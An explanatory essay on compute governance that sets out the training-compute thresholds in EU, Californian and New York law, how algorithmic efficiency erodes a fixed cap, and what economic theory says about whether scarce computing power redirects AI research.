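# Limits on computing power and the direction of AI research

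## Why governments look to computing power, and what they can limit

Compute governance means controlling AI chips, and what people run on them, to influence which AI systems get built and by whom. Present-day AI systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and this learning takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips in large data centres. Because AI depends on these chips, governments have begun to pay for domestic chip production, restrict chip sales to rival countries, give academic researchers time on public supercomputers and require developers to report very large projects. The usual reasons are safety, economic competition and national security. But AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so limiting it may change what they work on and how fast they make progress.

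### Compute and its uses

"Compute" is short for computing power, and it can refer to two quantities. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts arithmetic steps such as one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures how many of those steps a machine can perform each second, so it is related to FLOP as speed is to distance. A cluster (a group of linked chips that work as one machine) that can perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in a million seconds, a little under twelve days, if it never idled. A rule written in FLOP limits how much computation a developer may do, whereas a rule written in FLOP/s limits the speed of the machine, and a developer can sometimes reach the same total by running a slower machine for longer.

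Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into making one model, as when a company runs thousands of chips on a large share of the public internet to produce the model behind a new chatbot. Experiment compute goes into trial runs. Before the company commits to that project, its researchers may train twenty small versions to see which recipe learns fastest, then discard them. Inference compute goes into running the finished model, as when somebody asks the chatbot to shorten a letter.

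Running a trained model once, which is called inference, takes little computing power, but models are run a great many times. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload, and one by Google that inference used 60% of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021. Both are the companies' own figures and predate the chatbot boom. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the number of chips needed to train a leading model at 10,000 or 100,000, and the number needed to run a copy of it at a few.

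Arguments about compute often go wrong because they do not keep these uses separate. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models how AI systems might speed up AI research, counting only the inference compute that runs automated researchers. He warns that his results therefore do not cover the case in which training or experiments are the bottleneck. Experiment compute probably matters most for the direction of human research, because researchers use trial runs to find out whether a new method works. Small trials do not always settle this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many software innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

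### The case for compute as a policy lever

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, civil society and industry, base their case on the claims that computing power matters a great deal to the most capable systems and that governments can control it.

The first claim rests on thirteen years of growth in the training compute of notable models, which rose by a factor of about 350 million, doubling roughly every six months. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years over the same period, so most of the growth came from developers paying for larger clusters. They paid for them because of scaling laws, the regular improvement in a model's performance on its training task as compute, data and model size increase.

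The second claim depends on four properties.

Compute is detectable. One Amazon cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a building that uses so much power and water is hard to build secretly. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated. In 2020, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips and relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for the chip designs that data centres use. Two years after Sastry and colleagues, Barnett still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated.

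Data and algorithms are harder to restrict than compute. Once someone publishes a method, anyone can copy it with almost no effort, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Skilled people are a fourth input, but governments in free societies can rightly do little to control where they work or what they think about, and nobody has a good unit for measuring them. The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties, and rates data and algorithms no higher than "medium" on any of them.

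These scores are judgements rather than measurements, and several of the people who made them worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason. The properties also have limits, which the paper acknowledges. A satellite image of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing, and some powerful systems do not need a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took under 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Limiting computing power therefore works on large, general systems but much less well on small, specialised ones.

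### Five instruments

Compute governance policies differ in which quantity they regulate, and this difference matters more for research than how strict the rule is.

| Instrument | How it works | Quantity it touches | Uses within its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Developers must notify a regulator of training runs above a set size | FLOP in one training run (sometimes also the FLOP/s of a cluster) | Large training runs, with no ceiling on them |
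| Cap on single training runs | Developers may not exceed a set size | FLOP in one training run | Large training runs, and any experiment of that size |
| Cap on hardware or total use | A regulator limits how many chips enter the market, or how much a customer may use in all | FLOP/s in existence, or total FLOP over a period | Training, experiments and inference together |
| Export control | A government bars sales of powerful chips to named countries | FLOP/s and chip-to-chip bandwidth available there | All three, inside those countries |
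| Public allocation | A government gives chosen researchers time on its machines | Compute available to the recipients | Whatever the grant permits |

Several governments already use reporting thresholds, export controls and public allocations, but the two kinds of cap remain mostly proposals. A reporting threshold is a type of compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. It adds paperwork and scrutiny to large projects but doesn't take away any compute.

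A cap on single runs does forbid something, yet it leaves a lot of room. Under a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP a laboratory could still carry out a hundred trial runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each, or ten thousand of 10²², provided it had the chips. Barnett analyses a regime of this type, in which states prohibit training above a threshold and bring all large clusters into monitored data centres, while people go on using existing models as before. (His regime also restricts some research directly, which is a different sort of measure.)

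Under a cap on hardware, trial runs, the final training run and paying customers all draw on one fixed stock, so a laboratory that wants more for one must accept less for another. Sastry and colleagues discuss a yearly quota on AI chip production, but acknowledge that it would raise prices, hurt most those who already struggle to afford compute, and give the government no say in who gets the chips. Another of their options would have cloud companies limit each customer's total usage. A researcher trying to make training cheaper may hardly notice a cap on the size of individual training runs, while a quota could reduce the number of experiments they can run.

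An export control resembles a hardware cap on one country, but it can be evaded. Sastry and colleagues list smuggling, using chips just below the controlled specification, and renting access to machines abroad. Public allocation instead gives researchers more computing power. Programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource and its British counterpart exist because university researchers cannot match what companies spend. A grant of compute can make large-scale work possible for researchers who would otherwise have designed their projects to do without it. Funders can also choose which subjects to support. Sastry and colleagues connect this to "differential technological development", which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. A compute policy can therefore favour a line of research by making competing research harder or by funding the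 favoured line.

### What a fixed limit permits as methods improve

All of these instruments act on physical quantities, but what a given quantity can achieve changes over time. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers produce a better model with the same compute or, equivalently, an equally good model with less. In practice, the term often also covers better training data, which is why Epoch AI prefers "software progress".

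Researchers put a size on a single improvement with the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, for equal performance

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure for measuring an improvement in terms of training compute. Researchers train a model with compute C, apply the improvement and record the performance. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to perform as well. The gain is C′/C, so if the unimproved model would need five times the compute, the gain is 5. One example is Toolformer, a small language model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which was trained with about twenty times as much compute, on tests of factual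 knowledge and mathematics, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

The size of such a gain depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a model on human examples and ratings of good responses gave a gain of over 3,900 for following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language tests. They based their estimates on other people's published results instead of running experiments, and most of the estimates are lower bounds. The gain can also depend on the size of the model, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as a function of compute instead of a single number.

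Multiply the accumulated gains by the operations a developer really performs and the result is effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency × physical compute

Effective compute measures a training run by the amount of compute that an earlier year's methods would have needed for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical compute in leading training runs grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year and the efficiency of training methods by a factor of about 3, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 13.5. A cap on training runs would stop the growth in physical compute once developers reached it, but would not directly limit the gains in efficiency.

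Suppose a government caps runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency keeps tripling every year. After four years, efficiency has risen by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, so a run at the cap achieves what would have taken about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the cap began. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have had to lower the cap to about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP over those four years, and therefore to monitor much smaller clusters.

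How serious this erosion is depends on the purpose of the rule. Sastry and colleagues point out that where developers remain free to scale up, the most capable models at any time will still be those that use the most compute, so a regulator concerned with the leading models can still identify them that way. This argument does not apply to a cap meant to keep anyone from reaching a given level of capability.

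Tripling is also the low end of the published estimates, which run from about 3 to about 60 times a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to some 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or a little under threefold a year. They left out improvements made after the main training run. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Barnett also works. That analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later improvements. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute so far. The analyst got 60 by averaging those lines with weights he chose by judgement.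 The median line gives 16, and he forecasts 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares pairs of models and finds implied gains of 2 to 400 times a year. The median, near 10, falls between the two estimates above, but the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's best guess is also about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, the cap in the example would admit the equivalent of 10²⁹ FLOP after four years, rather than 8 × 10²⁶.

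The data behind all of these numbers are thin. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and Epoch AI reports a criticism by the economist Parker Whitfill that the approach of Ho and colleagues, which treats every laboratory as equally advanced at any given date, could put the growth rate off by as much as a factor of nine. The high figures also need care when applied to a cap, because some models need little compute only because they were trained on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. A cap that bound every developer would in time leave no larger models to distill, so efficiency might grow more slowly than the recent record suggests.

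The worked example also assumes that researchers keep finding improvements at the same rate after the cap, but the rate could rise or fall. Sastry and colleagues suggest that scrutiny of large runs could push developers towards algorithmic breakthroughs, though the incentive to find them is already very strong. They add that compute is itself arguably a driver of algorithmic progress, since experiments require it and some effects appear only at scale. If extra effort raised the yearly gain from threefold to fourfold, after four years the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow the equivalent of about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If scarce compute instead halved the pace of research, so that a threefold gain took two years, the cap would allow the equivalent of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly thirty times less. The effect of a limit on research therefore depends on whether it redirects researchers from large-scale projects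 towards efficiency, and on whether it slows efficiency research itself.

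## Which kinds of AI research the laws on training compute reach

The European Union, California, New York and, for a time, the US federal government have all set training compute thresholds in law. Developers who exceed a threshold must report, test or publish something, but may then continue. These duties could still steer research if they applied to some kinds of work and not others, which depends mostly on how each law defines training.

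### The thresholds and the duties above them

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds, both for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce either text or speech, or images or video from a written prompt. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Companies that put such a model on the EU market must write technical documentation, inform the firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model free of charge under an open-source licence are exempt from the documentation requirements.

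The Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and they class it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. This can happen before training starts, because companies reserve chips in advance and can estimate the total compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. Open-source developers are not exempt at this level.

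Both thresholds still applied in late 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the 10²⁵ threshold. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A developer that neglects its duties can therefore lose European customers, although the Act does not limit how much compute it can use for training. On 29 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, including requests to more than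 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal threshold has replaced it.

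California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people or causing $1 billion in damage. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that the law has a separate category of "large" developers for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A stricter bill passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*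 describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its final version largely follows California's law. Both use a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

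### What counts as training

A total of 10²⁵ FLOP could mean the final training run alone or all the compute a company used to develop the model. The difference matters for research because experiments can use more compute than the final run.

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute a developer uses to generate text privately for training, even text it discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. When it merges several models into one, it adds up the compute that went into each.

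Developers may leave out compute that improves the model only through what people learn from it. The guidelines give the example of exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. Developers may also leave out failed experiments with generated data, tests of the finished model, and the training of helper models that score its answers. If a laboratory uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on trial runs, finds a better method and then trains its product with 9 × 10²⁴, the product stays below the threshold of 10²⁵, even though the laboratory has used almost four times that amount in all.

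A second exemption covers research models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds the same exclusion in the article that sets the Act's scope. However, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that a model they never release may still fall under the Act. According to the Commission's FAQ, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for a product or service that others receive, or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

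California's law describes the training compute it covers more broadly and in less detail. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of the model.

The way regulators count compute also favors some kinds of efficiency over others. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Training with shorter, less precise numbers can therefore make each operation cheaper without lowering the regulatory total, whereas a method that needs fewer operations lowers both the cost and the total.

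### From pre-training to small experiments

Taken together, these definitions give the following picture for the main kinds of research.

| Kind of research | Does its compute count towards a threshold? | When does a duty follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale pre-training | Yes | When a general-purpose model crosses one of the lines |
| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Yes, on top of the pre-training total | When the sum crosses a line |
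| Inference scaling | No | Never, at any amount |
| Distillation | Training the small model counts; in the EU, training the large one does not | When the small model crosses a line by itself |
| Fine-tuning | Yes for the original developer; in the EU, another company becomes responsible above one third of the original compute | Seldom for outsiders |
| Specialised biological models | Yes under the revoked US order | Generally not under the laws now in force |
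| Interpretability | No | Never by itself |
| Small-scale work on architectures | No in the EU, if it only teaches researchers something | Practically never |

*Pre-training* is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text or images. The legislators had this stage in mind. The European Commission explains in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies develop.

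*Reinforcement learning* comes after pre-training. The model attempts problems, such as mathematical exercises, and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. This compute counts toward the thresholds in both the EU and California. Much of it goes into generating attempts, most of which may be useless, but the Commission's rule about discarded samples suggests that the compute spent on useless attempts counts too. Only the compute used to train a separate scoring model is excluded. Moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning therefore does not help a researcher stay under the thresholds.

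*Inference scaling* means getting better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or try a problem many times and choosing among the results. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the thresholds of the EU, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary code and found that none attaches any duty to inference compute. California's definition likewise counts only compute used to train or modify the model. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model must answer at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can use more compute on each answer. These figures do not come from an experiment, so they show the kind of gap that can open, not its usual size.

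The European Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. However, someone has to notice such a model first, whereas developers must report models above the threshold to the Commission.

In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a large "parent" model, and the Commission leaves the parent's training compute out of the small model's total. Its guidelines give a rule of thumb that training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much compute as learning from one. For example, training a parent with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the parent then generated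 a trillion tokens of private training text, that would take about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a small model with 20 billion parameters on that text and 9 trillion tokens of other material would take another 1.2 × 10²⁴. The developer would count the generation and the small model's training, a total of 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than 4% of the compute used to train the parent.

The exclusion is practical because a distilled model's developer may not know how much compute was used to train its parent models. If the same company made both models and also sells the parent, regulators will already have a record of the parent. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but the state later rewrote the act's definitions to follow California's.

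*Fine-tuning* adapts a finished model for a particular purpose with a modest amount of extra training. If the original developer does it, the compute counts toward the model's total. If someone else does it, the Commission makes them responsible for the new model only if the extra training takes more than a third of the original compute, which is more than 10²⁵ FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. CNAS (2023), an American security think tank, estimated that typical modifications cost a few hundred dollars, which buys far less compute than that. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present. It chose a relative limit partly so that researchers who adapt small models would not face a heavier burden than those who adapt large ones.

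*Biological models* no longer have their own threshold. The US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for them because a specialised model can be dangerous at a small size, although the protein model AlphaFold 2 was trained with too little compute to reach it. The EU also has a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, but it is used to identify general-purpose models, and a model that can predict only the shapes of proteins doesn't qualify. The EU guidelines also exclude models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solely to forecast weather, play chess or transcribe speech. California's law likewise applies only to models designed for general use.

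*Interpretability* research studies what happens inside a trained model, for example by tracing which internal signals lead to a given answer. It mostly involves running and inspecting existing models, and the Commission excludes purely diagnostic work from its count of training compute. The laws may help this field a little, because developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce the models' risks and so have a reason to fund research that improves these assessments.

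*Small-scale work on architectures*, the basic designs of neural networks, is further still from any threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip performs up to 989 trillion operations per second. A university group that ran 64 of them at half that speed for thirty days would perform about 8 × 10²² FLOP, just under the EU's lower threshold. Reaching the higher threshold would take the same chips ten years. The Commission raised the lower threshold after a public consultation, because its first set of examples included models that academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained purely for research.

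The laws therefore impose duties on developers of large general models and barely affect efficiency research. If they influence research at all, they encourage methods that regulators don't count, several of which (better training recipes, distillation, more compute per answer) also save money on training.

### Whether developers have responded

The strength of that push depends on what the duties cost in relation to the run. The Commission gives a formula for a developer's compute:

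training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of the peak achieved

With H100 chips at half their peak speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, that run costs about $11 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $112 million. The Commission's FAQ gives no estimate of what compliance costs. If we assume that a company hires ten specialists to meet its legal duties, at $300,000 a year each, the $3 million is more than a quarter of the cost of the smaller run but less than 3% of the cost of the larger one.

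A company whose next model would barely exceed 10²⁵ FLOP has some reason to stay below that threshold, particularly if it releases open-source models and would lose its exemption from the paperwork. A leading company that trains well above the threshold has very little reason to change course, because it can spread the cost of compliance staff over several models, and that cost is far smaller than a model's other expenses. The fines don't change this much, because a company can avoid them by complying.

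If the European threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP, more companies and public laboratories could afford to cross it as computing costs fall. At the slower of the two rates of decline that Sastry and colleagues found, a training run of that size would cost a quarter as much after five years. The fixed cost of compliance would then make up a larger share of each run's total cost. Ansari reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technological change makes this necessary, but sets no formula or timetable.

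If developers were responding, an unusual number of models would probably fall just below 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders can hardly check this, because companies often keep their totals secret. Regulators see more, but they too rely on figures that developers report, and no jurisdiction that Ansari examined has an independent technical way to verify them. Training spread over several sites makes such checks harder. The Commission also allows an error of 30% in either direction, so a model with a reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have taken nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵.

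In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, after usually making each generation larger. The change looks at first like a response to the law, because OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

Epoch AI attributes the decline in training compute to commercial reasons. By its account, OpenAI had found that extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model brought more improvement for the money than further pre-training. Applying the new method at full scale to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more compute and preparation, while competitors were releasing models quickly. Epoch AI also expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. These are outsiders' inferences, since OpenAI hasn't published the compute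 totals.

The incentives also suggest that regulation was not why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Reducing compute brings a developer regulatory relief only if the model falls below a threshold, which in Europe was 10²⁵ FLOP. The federal order had already been revoked, and California's law was not yet in force. A shift away from large training runs is therefore not enough to show that regulation caused it.

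The wider shift also has commercial causes. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and published charts of its scores on a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning still looked like good value, because companies had spent so little on it that even a large increase barely changed the total cost of training.

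Scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute only while it is a small share of that total. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that ratio, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the training total by 5.5. A model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of it for each stage, would reach 2.2 × 10²⁵ and cross the EU's higher threshold. Inference scaling never adds to this total, though the company pays for it with every answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari observes that capability increasingly comes from the period after training, through longer reasoning, software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and compression into models that run on ordinary computers. This shift has put a growing share of AI development outside the scope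 of the thresholds, though they don't appear to have caused it.

### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argues against the thresholds because the relation between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers keep finding ways to get better performance from less compute, and small recent models regularly beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. One of her examples is the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon model released the year before. As Ansari summarises her position, the thresholds also fail to account for improvements that developers make when a model is running. On this view, a fixed threshold would burden some harmless large models and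 miss some dangerous small ones.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended a more modest use of the same number earlier that year, in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that training compute is a crude proxy for risk, but point out that developers can calculate it easily and before a model exists, when its abilities can't yet be tested. They therefore want regulators to use it as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, and to base any safety requirements on the results.

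This answers part of Hooker's objection. If a filter catches a harmless model, it leads to an unnecessary inspection, and under the EU's law a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can present evidence that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Missed models are a harder problem because a model below the threshold normally gets no further review. The Commission can designate smaller models, but this helps only when it learns about them in time. California's legislature acknowledges in the findings of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

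The choice of measure also changes the law's effect on research. Under a compute threshold, a developer that matches the capability of another developer's model with a tenth of the operations may escape the duties altogether, so the law slightly rewards efficiency. A capability threshold would remove that reward, because both developers would owe the same tests and reports. The Commission says it may in future use benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, to decide which models count as general-purpose.

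## Economic theory on whether scarce compute redirects research

Current laws do not reduce anyone's computing power, so developers' reactions to them are a poor guide to what would happen if compute ran short. Economists have studied shortages of other inputs, especially labour, since the 1930s. They have found that scarcity can speed up or slow down the search for ways to use less of the scarce input, and have worked out the conditions under which each happens.

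### Scarcity as a spur to invention

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", one that uses less of whatever has become expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, traces the idea through economic history. H. J. Habakkuk claimed in 1962 that American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because workers were scarcer in America. Robert Allen has argued that the spinning jenny and other cotton machines spread quickly in eighteenth-century Britain, and slowly in France and India, because British wages were high, so each machine saved its owner more money.

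Scarcity of an input also discourages innovations that use it. Where workers are few and expensive, fewer of them can use a new machine, and firms profit less from adopting one. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) separates a price effect, which encourages innovations directed at scarce inputs, from a market size effect, which favours abundant ones. Their relative strength depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. At zero, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, such as one driver per lorry. Well above 1, they can swap one input for the other with little loss.

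In Acemoglu's 2010 paper, whether a shortage of workers speeds up technical progress as a whole depends on how better technology changes the value of one extra worker. The shortage encourages progress if better technology lowers that value, because machines take over workers' tasks, and discourages progress if better technology raises it. In one of the paper's examples, a variable between 0 and 1 measures how far machines have replaced labour. When a minimum wage raises pay from 4 units to 5, employment falls from 1/64 to 1/125, and the technology variable rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Employment therefore has to fall by almost half to produce a small change in technology. In most standard models of economic growth, technology makes labour more valuable, so scarcity slows progress.

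### The payoff from efficiency under a cap

Once a binding cap stops compute from growing, all further improvement has to come from better methods. This would be true even if researchers put the same effort into efficiency as before, or less, so it doesn't show that a cap makes developers work harder on efficiency.

Acemoglu's analysis helps to show when scarce compute would increase effort on efficiency. Better training methods multiply compute, so a threefold gain in efficiency lets one chip do the work of three. When technology multiplies the scarce input in this way, scarcity can encourage progress only if the elasticity of substitution between that input and the others is below 1. In the simplest version of his model, the scarce input must also earn a small enough share of income, which at an elasticity of 0.5 means less than the other input earns. This is because doubling efficiency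 lets each chip do twice as much work but also makes that work more plentiful, so each unit is worth less. A shortage of chips raises the reward for efficiency only where the fall in the value of each unit outweighs the gain in output.

The same logic applies to a single developer whose income depends on its effective compute (efficiency times physical compute). Suppose a cap cuts the developer's physical compute to a tenth of its previous level. The table shows how the cap changes the payoff from doubling efficiency under three illustrative assumptions.

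| How the developer's benefit depends on effective compute | Payoff from doubling efficiency, after the cut |
|---|---|
| It grows with the square root | 68% lower |
| Each doubling adds the same amount | Unchanged |
| It equals the fall in the model's error, and error shrinks with the power 0.05 of effective compute | 12% higher |

Nobody has established which row is closest to the truth. The third row follows the shape of the scaling laws, but those laws describe errors on a training task, and a small fall in error may be worth a lot of money if it lets a model do a job it previously could not. Developers have multiplied their spending year after year, which suggests they expect large models to earn disproportionately more. That would be closer to the first row, although fear of falling behind a rival could also explain the spending.

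The effect of a cap also depends on the developer's budget. If a company has a fixed sum to invest and a cap stops it from spending that money on larger runs, it may hire more researchers instead, which would shift effort towards efficiency in all three cases. If investors supplied the money in the hope of ever larger models, the budget itself may shrink, which is another example of the market size effect.

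### Experiments, final runs and the form of the cap

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that efficiency research also needs compute for experiments. Here a low elasticity of substitution has the opposite implication from before. If more thinking by researchers cannot replace trial runs, a developer may have a strong incentive to look for better methods but lack the compute to find them.

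How much a cap takes away from experiments depends on how developers divide their compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), only about $500 million of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs, artificially generated training data, basic research and models OpenAI never released.

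These numbers are rough. The totals come from documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. Even the high figure would be less than a quarter of the research and development total.

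Two smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of spending on research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. They warn that these are shares of spending, not operations. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail and researchers stop to find errors.

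The 2024 division is also dated, and the share of final runs may have changed a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, the year it released a flagship model with a smaller final run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's total commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

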